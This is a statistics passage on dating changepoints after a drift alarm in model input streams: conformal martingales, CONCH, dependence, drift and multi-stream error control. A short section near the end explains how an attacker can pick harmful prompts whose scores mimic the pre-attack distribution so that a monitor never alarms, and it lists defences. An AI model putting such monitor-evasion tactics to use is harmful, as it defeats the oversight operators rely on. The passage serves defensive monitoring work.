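Whether an alarm comes before the changepoint T depends only on the first T − 1 observations. These all come before the change, so an alarm before T is as likely as in a stream that never changes. For a confidence set to have 95% coverage for every T, the probability of ever raising an alarm on an unchanged stream must therefore be at most 5%. A monitor with a finite average run length cannot meet this condition, because it is certain to raise a false alarm eventually.

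For example, suppose false alarms arrive at a constant rate with an average run length of 100,000 inputs. If the change comes at input 300,000, a false alarm precedes it about 95% of the time. A set computed at the first alarm can therefore contain the changepoint at most 5% of the time.

The alternative is to require coverage only when the alarm is not a false one:

P(T ∈ C | τ ≥ T) ≥ 1 − α.

In one simulation by Saha and Ramdas with T = 500, their confidence set contained the changepoint in 90.2% of the runs in which the alarm followed the change, but in only 54.6% of all runs. These figures imply that about 40% of the runs had a false alarm before the change.

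The operator doesn't know whether an alarm is real or false. Suppose a service has one real change a year and a false alarm every hundred days. Nearly four fifths of its confidence sets will follow false alarms, and none of those can contain a changepoint. A narrow set doesn't show that the change is real, because the unusual run of scores that caused a false alarm can also rule out most candidates. The operator should look for independent evidence of a change, such as an entry in the maintenance log, before relying on the date.

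Unconditional coverage is possible if the change is known to come early. Chen, Wang and Samworth (2021), in *Inference in high-dimensional online changepoint detection*, construct a confidence interval for the time of a shift in the mean of independent normal data with many coordinates. They require an average run length of at least γ and assume that the last observation before the change comes no later than position 2αγ, which keeps the chance of an earlier false alarm at or below α/2. With γ = 100,000 and α = 0.05, the guarantee covers changes in the first 10,000 inputs.

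### From known distributions to classes of distributions

The older work concerns CUSUM. Its last restart before the alarm is a natural estimate of the last old observation.

Wu (2004), in *Bias of estimator of change point detected by a CUSUM procedure*, studied the error of this estimate in runs where the alarm followed the change. Suppose the mean of normal data with standard deviation 1 rises from −0.25 to 0.25, as the detector's designer expected. The estimate after a CUSUM alarm is then an eighth of a position too early on average, whereas the corresponding estimate from a long record of fixed length has an average error of about zero. This bias is tiny compared with the typical distance between the estimate and the true changepoint, about 12 positions. The bias is larger if the designer misjudged the change. In simulations where the mean rose to 1 instead of 0.25, the estimates were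 about six positions too early on average.

An error of 12 positions matters to someone deciding which images to read again, so the estimate needs a confidence statement. Ding, in *A lower confidence bound for the change point* (2003), gave a lower bound for the changepoint after a CUSUM alarm, and Wu added a confidence set in 2007. Both methods assume that the old and new distributions are known members of an exponential family, a class that includes the normal distributions. Their guarantees hold only asymptotically.

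Saha and Ramdas tested Wu's set on small shifts in a normal mean. Its conditional coverage was 77% to 84%, below the 90% target. Their own set had coverage of 90% to 92% and was slightly narrower.

Their 2025 method works after any detector, because it only needs to run the detector on simulated data. In the simplest case, with known densities f₀ and f₁, it tests each candidate t in two ways:

- If the change came later than t, the inputs from t onwards begin with old ones. The method multiplies the ratios f₀/f₁ over stretches that start at t.
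- If the change came earlier than t, the inputs just before t are new. The method multiplies the ratios f₁/f₀ over stretches that end at t − 1.

It rejects t if any of these products reaches 2/(αr_t), where r_t is the probability of no alarm before t in an unchanged stream. The factor of 2 allows for the two kinds of evidence.

The new distribution can also be unknown, as long as it belongs to a specified class. The old distribution can belong to a class too, but the two classes must not overlap. Early false alarms must also be most likely under the same member of the old class at every position, so that the operator can use that member to calculate a safe value of r_t.

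When the mean rose from 0 to 1 at position 500, the 90% set contained 12 positions on average if both distributions were known. It contained 24 if the analyst knew only that the old mean was at most 0.25 and the new one at least 0.75. A variant simulates many streams with a change at each candidate position and uses them to set the threshold. With known distributions, it reduced the average size from 12 positions to 9 and the coverage from 94% to 91%. It also allows dependence between inputs if the analyst can simulate it.

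These methods suit a sensor with a well-understood error distribution, but nobody can specify two separate classes that contain the old and new distributions of mammograms. The method that Saha and Ramdas published in June 2026 does not require these classes.

### Testing each candidate forwards and backwards

The 2026 method runs conformal test martingales, the betting scheme used earlier for detection, forward and backward from every candidate changepoint. The forward martingale tests whether the change came later than the candidate, and the backward one tests whether it came earlier.

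For candidate t, the forward gambler ranks each input from t onwards among the inputs since t. If t is the true changepoint, all these inputs are new, so the ranks are random and the bets are fair. If the change came later, the inputs start with old ones and then switch to new ones, so the gambler's wealth tends to grow. The lower set contains every t from 2 to τ for which the forward wealth never exceeds

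1 / (αr_t).

The backward gambler starts at t − 1 and moves towards the beginning of the stream, ranking each input among those already visited. If t is the true changepoint, all these inputs come from before the change. If the change came earlier, the gambler visits post-change inputs first and pre-change inputs later. The upper set contains every t for which the backward wealth never exceeds 1/(βr_t), where β is the error allowed for this set.

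Both gamblers are necessary. When the candidate is later than the change, the forward gambler receives only new inputs and has no change to detect, so the lower set tends to include most positions from the change to the alarm. The upper set similarly tends to include most positions before the change. The two-sided set contains the candidates that are in both sets, and its conditional coverage is at least 1 − α − β.

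Suppose an unchanged stream has an 80% chance of reaching t without an alarm, so r_t = 0.8. With α = 0.05, the wealth threshold is 1/(0.05 × 0.8) = 25 instead of 20. The higher threshold limits misses to 4% of all runs, or 5% of the 80% that reach t.

The table shows roughly how many new scores the forward gambler needs to rule out a candidate that is too early. It assumes that every new score exceeds every old one, and that the gambler bets nothing before the change and then uses the bet 1 + λ(p − 0.5) with λ = 1.

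| Old scores from the candidate to the change | New scores needed at threshold 20 | At threshold 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9 | 10 |
| 10 | 11 | 12 |
| 5 | 18 | 21 |
| 1 | Typically never enough | Typically never enough |

A value of 0.8 for r_t therefore requires only a few extra observations. Candidates close to the change are harder to rule out, because new scores soon outnumber the few old ones in the ranking. With a single old score, the typical wealth peaks at about 2.

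A real gambler has to learn when and how to bet, which takes more data. Saha and Ramdas use a learning method that starts a new learner at every input and gives more weight to learners that have done well recently.

The threshold is higher for changes that come late relative to the average run length. If false alarms arrive at a constant rate and the average run length is 100,000 inputs, r_t is about 0.37 at input 100,000, which gives a threshold of about 54. At input 300,000, r_t is about 0.05 and the threshold is about 400. An operator who expects long periods without a change can keep the confidence sets narrow by choosing a detector with fewer false alarms.

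### Why the lower set has the stated coverage

The proof considers only the gambler who starts at the true changepoint T.

1. The lower set can miss T after a true alarm only if this gambler's wealth exceeds 1/(αr_T) by time τ. The probability of this is no greater than the probability that the wealth would ever exceed that level if the stream continued forever.
2. All the inputs from T onwards are new and exchangeable, so the bets are fair. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth ever exceeds 1/(αr_T) is at most αr_T.
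3. The probability of no alarm before T is r_T, since it depends only on old inputs.
4. The probability of a miss given a true alarm is therefore at most αr_T/r_T = α.

Ville's inequality covers all possible stopping points at once, so the proof works however the detector chooses when to stop. The proof uses the exchangeability of the new inputs over all runs and divides by r_T only at the end, so it doesn't need the data to be exchangeable among the runs with a true alarm.

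The proof for the upper set is the same, with the old inputs in reverse order. The lower set requires only that the new inputs are exchangeable, and the upper set only that the old ones are. Both proofs leave out T = 1, where the change precedes all the data.

### Estimating the chance of no early alarm

If the detector works on conformal p-values, as CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts can, the operator can estimate r_t by simulation, in the same way as a CUSUM threshold. The operator generates streams of uniform random numbers, runs the detector on each, and counts how many reach t without an alarm. If 80 of 100 streams do, the estimate is 0.8.

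Saha and Ramdas used 100 streams in their experiments on normal data. The estimate is noisy, but the coverage guarantee still holds because the simulations are independent of the real data. Given the estimate, the probability of a miss is at most α times the estimate, which on average equals the true r_t. An estimate that is too low on average is also safe, because it raises the threshold. If no simulated stream reaches t, the threshold is infinite and t stays in the set.

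The same kind of simulation works for monitors with a fixed reference sample, as long as the scores have no ties or the monitor breaks ties at random. However, the operator has to simulate a new reference sample for each stream.

The operator does not need simulation if the detector's probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most ζ. An unchanged stream then reaches any given position without an alarm with probability at least 1 − ζ, so the operator can use r_t = 1 − ζ at every t. With ζ = 0.05 and α = 0.05, the threshold is 21.1. The conditional martingale with α = δ = 0.05 has a total false-alarm probability of up to 9.75%, which raises the threshold to 22.2.

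The two-sided set's coverage over all runs is then at least (1 − α − β)(1 − ζ), or 85.5% when α, β and ζ are all 0.05. To reach 95%, an operator could set ζ = 0.025 and α = β = 0.0125, which raises the wealth threshold to 82.

The false-alarm rate of some detectors, such as a CUSUM that assumes normal scores, depends on the unknown old distribution. For these, Saha and Ramdas suggest using a separate historical sample from the old distribution. The operator shuffles the sample many times, runs the detector on each shuffled version, and uses the share of runs that reach t without an alarm as the estimate. This estimate is zero beyond the end of the sample, so later candidates always stay in the set. A service that has processed a million inputs would therefore need about a million historical ones.

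### Results on digits, wines and simulated data

In an experiment with handwritten digits, the first 399 images were 3s and the rest were 7s, so the change came at T = 400. The score was the log of a classifier's probability for a 7 minus the log of its probability for a 3, and the detector was a conformal CUSUM. The 90% two-sided confidence set was [395, 400]. When the share of 7s rose from 20% to 80% instead, the set was [396, 407].

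The first set probably ends exactly at the change by luck. The backward gambler for candidate 401 sees only one new image, which would typically raise the wealth to about 2. The lower end is closer to what the table above suggests, since a candidate five positions early is already hard to rule out.

The wine experiment simulates a bottling line on which red wine accidentally replaces white. The first 399 wines were white. The score was the absolute error of a model trained to predict the quality of white wines, so each wine also needed a quality rating. Saha and Ramdas computed only the lower set, because the winery wants to know which bottles it can safely sell. At the 90% level, the smallest candidate was 387, so the winery could treat the first 386 bottles as white and would hold back 13 white bottles unnecessarily. The set contained nearly every position from 387 to 499, as expected for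 a lower set.

Each of these results comes from a single stream. In simulations with a change in a normal mean at position 500, coverage was close to the 90% target or above it:

| Change in the mean (standard deviation 1) | Coverage after a true alarm | Average delay | Average size of the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 93% | 40 | 11 |
| −0.75 to 0.75 | 94% | 48 | 15 |
| −0.5 to 0.5 | 96% | 67 | 26 |

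The sizes are averages over runs with a delay of at least 5 ln T, or about 31 inputs.

The last row has the same size of shift as the 2025 experiment with known distributions, where the sets contained 9 or 12 positions and the average delay was 13. The delay is longer here partly because the detector's threshold was 50,000, compared with 1,000 in the earlier experiment. The distribution-free set was more than twice as wide, even though it had more data after the change.

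The method also takes more computation as the stream grows. For an alarm at input τ, testing every candidate in both directions requires computing up to about τ² p-values, which is a million at input 1,000 and ten billion at input 100,000.

### Fast alarms and wide sets

A fast alarm is good for safety but leaves little data for dating the change. If the alarm comes three inputs after the change, the forward gambler has at most four new scores. Each can multiply the wealth by at most 1.5, so together they can multiply it by at most about 5. The lower set will then usually include nearly every earlier position. Chen and colleagues note the same conflict between fast detection and precise dating.

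Saha and Ramdas varied the delay by changing the CUSUM threshold, again with a mean that rose from −1 to 1:

| First new observation | CUSUM threshold | Average delay | Shortest delay included in the size | Average size of the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10,000 | 36 | 25 | 21 |
| 4,500 | 90,000 | 46 | 34 | 131 |
| 500 | 50,000 | 43 | 38 | 9 |
| 4,500 | 450,000 | 58 | 51 | 9 |

For the change at position 4,500, the sets were about a fifteenth as large when the average delay was only 12 inputs longer. This comparison overstates the effect because the sizes in the last row exclude runs with delays of up to 50 inputs. There is still reason to expect a large effect, because a gambler who started thousands of inputs before the change has learned from a long stretch without one and must adjust before betting heavily. In runs with a fast alarm, the lower set may therefore include thousands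 of distant candidates, and a few such runs are enough to raise the average size.

The theory has a similar condition. Let δ be the distance between 0.5 and the probability that a new score exceeds an old one. If the detector's threshold rises as the change comes later, the expected size of the two-sided set stays bounded among runs in which the alarm comes at least s ln T inputs after the change, provided s is large enough relative to 1/δ⁴. With a smaller s, the set can grow, but it still shrinks as a share of T. The delay also must not be exponentially long compared with T, because the backward gambler needs enough old data. Unlike the coverage guarantee, these results assume independent observations.

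The constants in the theorem are far too large for practical use. Even if every new score exceeds every old one and the gambler always uses the best bet, the theorem requires s to be above 8,400. For T = 500, that means a delay of more than 52,000 inputs. In the simulations, 38 inputs were enough for a confidence set of about 9 positions.

An operator can get a narrower set without slowing the detector down. The coverage proof for the lower set holds however long the forward gamblers bet, so they can continue after the alarm with the same thresholds. A hospital can take the model out of use immediately, keep scoring new images, and remove candidates from the lower set as evidence accumulates. The candidates are still the positions up to the original alarm. Extra data don't narrow the upper set, because the backward gamblers use only inputs from before each candidate.

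Chen and colleagues also allow extra observations after the alarm. The guarantee on the interval's length requires these observations, but the coverage guarantee does not. With enough of them, the interval is about as long as the average detection delay, up to a logarithmic factor.

### What to do with each bound

Let L be the smallest candidate in the lower set and U the largest in the upper set. The operator can treat inputs before L as old and inputs from U onwards as new. In the second digit experiment, the two-sided set was [396, 407], so images up to 395 count as old, images from 407 onwards count as new, and the 11 in between could be either.

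A hospital can use the lower bound to decide which of the model's past outputs to recheck. If the bound is image 387, the hospital can start its review there. If it needs only this bound, it can assign the whole permitted error to the lower set, which makes the bound tighter than in a two-sided set.

The lower bound also holds over all runs, even if the detector has only a bounded average run length. After a false alarm, every input up to τ is old, so the statement that the inputs before L are old is true. It can be wrong only after a true alarm, and the proof above shows that this error has probability at most αr_T ≤ α. This doesn't contradict the earlier impossibility result, because the statement allows the change to come after the alarm.

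For retraining or recalibration, the operator can use the images from the upper bound U onward, which keeps old images out of a sample that should represent the new scanner. But there may be few images from U to the alarm. With a delay of 40, there would be at most 41, which might be enough to adjust a decision threshold roughly but not to retrain a model. If the new distribution persists, the operator can add images that arrive after the alarm.

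Unlike the lower bound, the upper bound has no protection against false alarms. If nothing has changed, the images from U onwards still come from the original distribution, and recalibrating the model on a few dozen of them could make it worse. The operator should therefore confirm the change before using these images.

The two-sided set is best for finding the cause, because the operator can compare it with the dates of known events. If the operator uses both bounds, the chance that at least one is wrong after a true alarm is at most α + β.

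An analyst with a parametric model can also use the set to estimate what changed. For each candidate t in the set, Saha and Ramdas use the inputs between t and the alarm to compute a confidence interval for the new mean that stays valid at a random stopping time. They then combine the intervals into one range. If the set for T has an error of at most α and the intervals add an error of η, the range contains the new mean with probability at least 1 − α − η after a true alarm. A fast alarm makes this range wide too, since it leaves few new observations for estimating the mean.

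## When exchangeability or the single-change assumption fails

Real input streams contain daily cycles, repeated messages, slow trends and intermittent faults. These violate the assumptions behind the guarantees, but the results can still look normal.

### Daily cycles, bursts and retries

Suppose an assistant receives short questions at night and long ones during the day, and the score is message length. After 200 night messages, the first daytime messages all rank above everything before them. A gambler with a wealth of 1 who bets on high scores with λ = 1 passes a threshold of 20 at the eighth daytime message. The stream isn't exchangeable, but the test has only detected the usual change from night to day.

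More data does not solve the problem. After a hundred days, the pool may hold equal numbers of day and night messages, so the p-values for a whole day are spread evenly between 0 and 1, but the daytime p-values still lie between 0.5 and 1. A gambler who notices this each morning can multiply the wealth by 20 in about 14 messages. The same happens with a fixed reference sample, even if it covers every hour of the week.

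Retries are just as bad. If a program sends one unusually long message eight times, each copy ranks near the top, and together the copies can trigger an alarm.

Dependence also affects methods that shuffle a stored record. Suppose messages come in bursts of ten with the same score, and an analyst tests for a change by comparing the averages of the record's two halves. Shuffling breaks up the bursts, so the difference varies about √10, or 3.2, times as much in real records as in shuffled ones. A test at the 5% level then finds a change in more than half of the records with no change. CONCH, the permutation method for stored records, can reject the true changepoint for the same reason, and its confidence set may then be narrow but miss the changepoint.

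To handle retries, the operator can keep only the first copy of each request. To handle heavy users, the operator can keep one randomly chosen message per user. The guarantee then assumes that users, rather than messages, are exchangeable.

For a daily cycle, the operator can rank each message only among earlier messages from the same hour. This is a Mondrian method, a type that Barber, Candès and colleagues describe in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* as assuming exchangeability only within groups. Ranking within hours removes the cycle but not the bursts, and it fails if some event raises all the scores on one day. It also divides the pool into 24 smaller ones, or 168 if the days of the week differ, so early shifts are harder to detect.

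Hore and Ramdas give a version of CONCH for dependent data, called CONCH-DEP, which assumes that observations more than m positions apart are independent. For each candidate changepoint t, it keeps observation t and every (m + 1)-th observation before it, and observation t + 1 and every (m + 1)-th observation after it, then runs CONCH on those. With m = 9 and a record of 1,000 observations, each test uses only about 100 of them.

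The coverage guarantee also requires that each segment is stationary, meaning that its joint distribution does not change over time, and that the two segments are independent. The independence requirement is awkward because observations t and t + 1 are neighbours and both stay in the test. Skipping m observations after t would remove the problem if dependence across the change also extends at most m positions.

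Hore and Ramdas tried the method on two kinds of dependent data, with 500 observations and a change after the 200th. The first kind satisfied the method's assumptions, and the confidence set lay within [169, 227] when they knew the distributions and within [180, 215] when they estimated them. In the second kind, each value keeps half of the previous deviation from the mean, so the dependence weakens over time but never reaches zero. With m = 3, the ranges were [160, 220] with known distributions and [180, 220] with estimated ones. Each result comes from a single record, so the results give little evidence about coverage, and the ranges were probably narrower with estimated distributions by chance.

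A daily cycle violates stationarity, but spacing can also help with this. With hourly averages and a spacing of 24, the values before the candidate all come from one hour of the day, and those after it all come from the next hour. If the days are independent and identically distributed apart from the change, the values on each side of the true changepoint are exchangeable.

### Days, weeks and years as units

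Another remedy combines many dependent observations into one larger unit. Jain and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Distribution-Free Changepoint Inference for Rainfall Patterns*, treat a year of daily rainfall as one observation. Wet days follow wet days and seasons repeat, so days are not exchangeable, but years might be. They reduce each year's 365 values to one number, the strength of a rhythm at a chosen frequency, and shuffle the years on each side of a candidate changepoint. The days within a year may depend on one another in any way. However, the method assumes that the years before the change are exchangeable with one another, as are the years after it, which rules out a warming trend or a multi-year oscillation. They tested the method only on simulated rainfall.

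A hospital could use days as units, or weeks if weekends differ from weekdays, but this dates the change less precisely. Sixty days of images become 60 observations, and the confidence set contains days instead of individual images. If the record ends three days after the change, a 95% confidence set cannot exclude the two days before the change, even if the old and new days are perfectly distinguishable. This follows from the counting argument given earlier for short records.

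If the hospital replaces a scanner on a Wednesday, that week's data come partly from the old scanner and partly from the new one, so no split between weeks is correct. The hospital can instead test each week as the one containing the change, leaving that week in place and separately shuffling the weeks before it and the weeks after it.

### Gradual drift

If a lens slowly clouds over, no single position separates the old kind of image from the new, so there is no true changepoint for a confidence set to cover. A method that assumes one abrupt change may still return a narrow set. Suppose a record has 1,000 inputs, and the average score is constant for the first 400 and then rises linearly. Ignoring noise, the best-fitting single step is near position 630. A hospital that rechecked only the images after that point would miss about the first 230 affected ones.

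Under gradual drift, only one of Saha and Ramdas's two bounds remains valid after a live alarm. Their upper set requires only that the inputs before the change are exchangeable, so if the alarm came after the drift began, the largest candidate in the set is still a valid latest date for its beginning. The lower set fails because the scores keep rising, which means the gambler who starts at the true beginning can win. The set then tends to exclude the true beginning and put the lower bound too late, so the hospital rechecks too few images. No method can fully fix this, because a drift may begin too gradually to be detected in the data.

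Detectors can still raise an alarm when the inputs drift gradually. Liu and colleagues simulated scores whose average rose by between 0.015 and 0.05 standard deviations per input, and measured the delay from the start of the drift to the alarm. They did not try to date the start, and their theory of detection delay covers only a change to a fixed new distribution. Even their slowest drift was more than a hundred times faster than that of a lens that moves the score by one standard deviation over three months, at 100 images a day. At the lens's speed, a growing reference pool would absorb much of the drift, so a fixed reference sample is safer.

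Barber and colleagues prove that prediction intervals lose only a little coverage when drift is mild. Their bound on the loss depends on how much the distribution of the data changes when the newest observation is swapped with an older one. They measure this change by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If the observations are independent and each old one's distribution is within 0.01 of the newest one's by this measure, an interval loses at most two percentage points of coverage. Giving less weight to old observations can reduce the loss further.

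This result doesn't carry over to changepoint sets. CONCH shuffles hundreds of observations at once, and Barber and colleagues point out that swapping two noisy observations in a drifting series may be undetectable even when most full shuffles of the series are easy to detect. A similar bound for CONCH would usually be too weak to be useful.

When drift is gradual, it makes more sense to report a period of change rather than a single date, or to ask a different question, such as which inputs the drift affects. Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2026) try to answer that question in *Drift Localization using Conformal Predictions*. A hospital could use such a method to find that only images from one room have changed.

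### Several changes, or one that ends

Suppose a fault affects images 301 to 700 in a record of 1,000, and then someone repairs it. Every candidate changepoint leaves a change on at least one side. If the normal and faulty scores don't overlap, the 95% confidence set from MCP, the method that tests the ranks on each side, would be empty by the rough calculation used earlier.

CONCH with a likelihood-ratio score compares each candidate with the most likely changepoint, so the most likely one always gets a p-value of 1 and the set is never empty. Suppose every normal image is more likely under the old distribution than the new one by the same factor, and every faulty image is more likely under the new one by that factor. An exact count of the shuffles then gives the 95% set [290, 310]. This set contains the start of the fault, but an operator who assumed a single change would also treat images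 701 to 1,000 as faulty, and might recalibrate the model on a mixture of faulty and normal images.

Isolated faults are less harmful. *Conformal Changepoint Localization and Root Cause Analysis with Corrupted Observations* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) considers records in which noise replaces each observation independently with the same probability. Shuffling observations within the true segments still leaves the distribution unchanged, so the coverage guarantee holds, but the confidence sets can become too wide to be useful. Yu and colleagues narrow them by giving less weight to observations that a classifier is very uncertain about.

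If there are K changes, CONCH can test each possible list of K positions by shuffling the data within each of the K + 1 segments. The set of lists that pass contains the true list with probability at least 1 − α. This suits the temporary fault, where K = 2 and a record of 1,000 has 498,501 possible pairs. With four changes there are about 41 billion lists, which is too many to test.

The analyst must also know K, and as explained earlier, no distribution-free method can give a useful upper limit on the number of changes.

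CONCH-SEG, also by Hore and Ramdas, is the practical alternative. It uses a separate algorithm to estimate the changepoints, cuts the record halfway between neighbouring estimates, and runs CONCH on each piece. In a simulated record of 1,500 observations, the changes came after positions 150, 500, 820 and 1,100. The initial estimates were 150, 497, 820 and 1,091, and the confidence sets were [145, 152], [483, 515], [820, 821] and [1084, 1103].

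All four sets contain the true position, but this method has no proven coverage because it uses the same data to cut the record and to test the pieces. A variant that uses separate data for the two steps has a coverage guarantee only in the limit as the record grows. Even if each set had 95% coverage, the chance that at least one was wrong could be as high as 20%.

Live monitors can miss a short fault. With the linear bet, five images can multiply the wealth by at most 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, so a gambler who starts with 1 can't reach 20. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) describes a version of CUSUM that researchers have modified to detect temporary changes, but that version requires the distributions before and during the change.

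After an alarm, the forward gamblers can continue on new images to narrow the lower set, as advised earlier, but they must stop at a repair. Otherwise, the return of normal images would count as evidence against the true changepoint.

### Many monitors at once

If a company runs 100 independent monitors, each with a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, the chance that at least one does is over 99%. On average, five will.

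The company can keep the combined false-alarm probability at 5% by raising each monitor's threshold, here from 20 to 2,000, as with several scores on one stream. With p-values of 0.95 and the linear bet, a monitor then needs 21 inputs to raise an alarm instead of 9.

Many teams would accept a few false alarms if most alarms were real. The false discovery rate is the expected share of reported streams that have not changed. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, show that this rate conflicts with the average run length. If no stream ever changes but a false alarm is certain eventually, a team that stops at the first alarm will report only false changes, so its false discovery rate is 100% however long the alarm took.

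They therefore measure error relative to monitoring time. Their error over patience is the largest possible value of

error rate when monitoring stops / expected monitoring time,

over all stopping rules and all positions of the changes. If a team wants a false discovery rate of at most 5% and expects to monitor for at most 10,000 inputs per stream, it sets this ratio to 0.05/10,000, or 0.000005. It can still decide when to stop by looking at the data.

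The e-d-BH method runs one e-detector per stream, such as a Shiryaev–Roberts total. With K streams and a permitted ratio of α, it finds the largest k for which the k highest totals are all at least K/(αk), and reports those k streams. With 100 streams and the ratio above, a stream must reach a total of 20 million to be reported alone, but ten streams can be reported together if each reaches 2 million.

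Dandapanthula and Ramdas's method can also control the ordinary false discovery rate at any stopping time, if the monitors use test martingales that share one unit of wealth over time. At a level of 5%, a single stream needs a wealth of 2,000 to be flagged alone, while ten streams flagged together need 200 each.

The streams may depend on one another, but each e-detector must stay valid given the past of all the streams. Suppose one clinic's scores help predict the next rank at another. A bet that is fair given only the second clinic's past may then be favourable given both clinics' pasts, in which case the guarantee fails.

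Dependence matters even more for dating. *Distribution-free root cause analysis* (Hore and Ramdas, 2026) constructs a confidence set for the stream that changed first, which is a natural place to look for the cause. Its basic method assumes that the streams are independent, and an extension handles dependent ones. The rainfall study shows how much this assumption can matter. Jain and Bhattacharjee simulated 60 years of rainfall at several stations, with a change at every station after year 30. They compared shuffling the years separately at each station with shuffling them jointly, which keeps all the stations' values for a year together. The table shows the results for 32 stations, where the amplitude of the rhythm rose by about half and the target coverage was 90%.

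| Average correlation between stations | Coverage, separate shuffles | Coverage, joint shuffles | Average years in the set, separate | Average years in the set, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 99% | 1.7 | 4.2 |
| 0.35 | 51% | 93% | 5.3 | 33.2 |
| 0.66 | 35% | 90% | 6.9 | 40.6 |

A wet year raises the values at all stations, so averaging over stations does not remove its effect. Shuffling each station separately breaks up these shared effects and makes the estimated date look more reliable than it is. With a weaker change and strong correlation, the coverage of this method fell from 59% with 8 stations to 30% with 32.

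Joint shuffles allow any dependence between stations within a year. The resulting confidence sets are much wider, covering up to 40 of the 51 candidate years, because correlated stations provide less information about the date of the change. A company with clinics in one region should likewise shuffle whole days, keeping each day's data from all clinics together, since a holiday or flu outbreak affects them all.

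### Inputs chosen to evade the monitor

A change in the inputs can accidentally leave the distribution of scores the same, but an attacker who knows the scoring rule can cause such a change on purpose. The attacker writes many harmful prompts, computes their scores, and sends only prompts whose scores match random draws from the distribution of scores before the attack. The scores then have the same distribution as they would without an attack, so the chance of an alarm stays at its false-alarm level, however long the monitor runs.

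A longer record or a larger reference sample doesn't help. If the attacker later becomes careless, the confidence set will date the change in the scores, which may come long after the change in the inputs.

The operator can keep the scoring rule secret or monitor several scores, but this works only while the attacker cannot learn or match all of them. An attacker who sees the model's confidence may be able to guess a score based on it. The operator can also inspect a random sample of inputs, which does not depend on a score. If 2% of the traffic is harmful, a sample of 150 inputs contains at least one harmful input with probability 95%, though the inspector must still recognise it.

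### Checks on the operator's own data

An operator can replay a period known to be quiet, for example by running a fresh monitor with a 5% false-alarm probability on each of 20 quiet weeks. If the assumptions hold and the weeks are independent, the chance of five or more alarms is at most 0.3%.

The team should then shuffle the inputs within each week and run the monitor again many times. If the monitor uses a fixed reference sample, the shuffle must include the reference scores. If the shuffled data also cause too many alarms, the software probably has a fault, for instance in how it handles ties. If only the original order causes too many, shuffling whole days while keeping the messages within each day in order helps to find out why. Alarms that persist suggest cycles or bursts within the day, while alarms that disappear suggest a trend or a change over the week.

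This check cannot prove that the assumptions hold. Even with no alarms in 20 weeks, the true weekly alarm rate could be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. A week-long replay is also weak evidence about how a monitor will behave over years, and the period assumed to be quiet may contain an unnoticed change.

The team can test localisation by inserting artificial changes into quiet records. In each record, it picks a position at random and blurs every later image or replaces it with one from another scanner. It then measures how often the confidence set contains that position and how long the alarm takes. With 200 independent records and a true coverage of 95%, the measured coverage has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points.

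The images before and after the inserted change should stay in their original order. Hore and Ramdas measured CONCH's coverage on independent simulated data, where exchangeability holds by design. That checks the method and the code but does not test for dependence in a particular hospital's stream. Inserted changes are also limited because a real change may look nothing like blur. Inserting gradual and temporary changes as well helps show what the output looks like when the single-change model is wrong.

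An empty confidence set is evidence against the assumptions. It always misses the true changepoint, so if the assumptions hold, a 95% set is empty at most 5% of the time. An empty set does not show whether the cause is dependence, drift or a second change.

Some scores, such as the likelihood ratio, can never produce an empty confidence set, so a non-empty set from one of them is no reassurance that the assumptions hold. The score that Jain and Bhattacharjee describe also rules out empty sets, because it measures the distance from a candidate to the estimated year. Yet up to 6% of the sets in their main simulations were empty, so those runs must have used another score or broken ties at random.

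If nothing changed, we expect the confidence set to span almost the whole record. A set that wide can also occur when a change is too small to date or too close to the end of the record. If the method repeatedly gives narrow sets when nothing appears to have changed, the operator should suspect dependence in the stream before trusting any date it returns.
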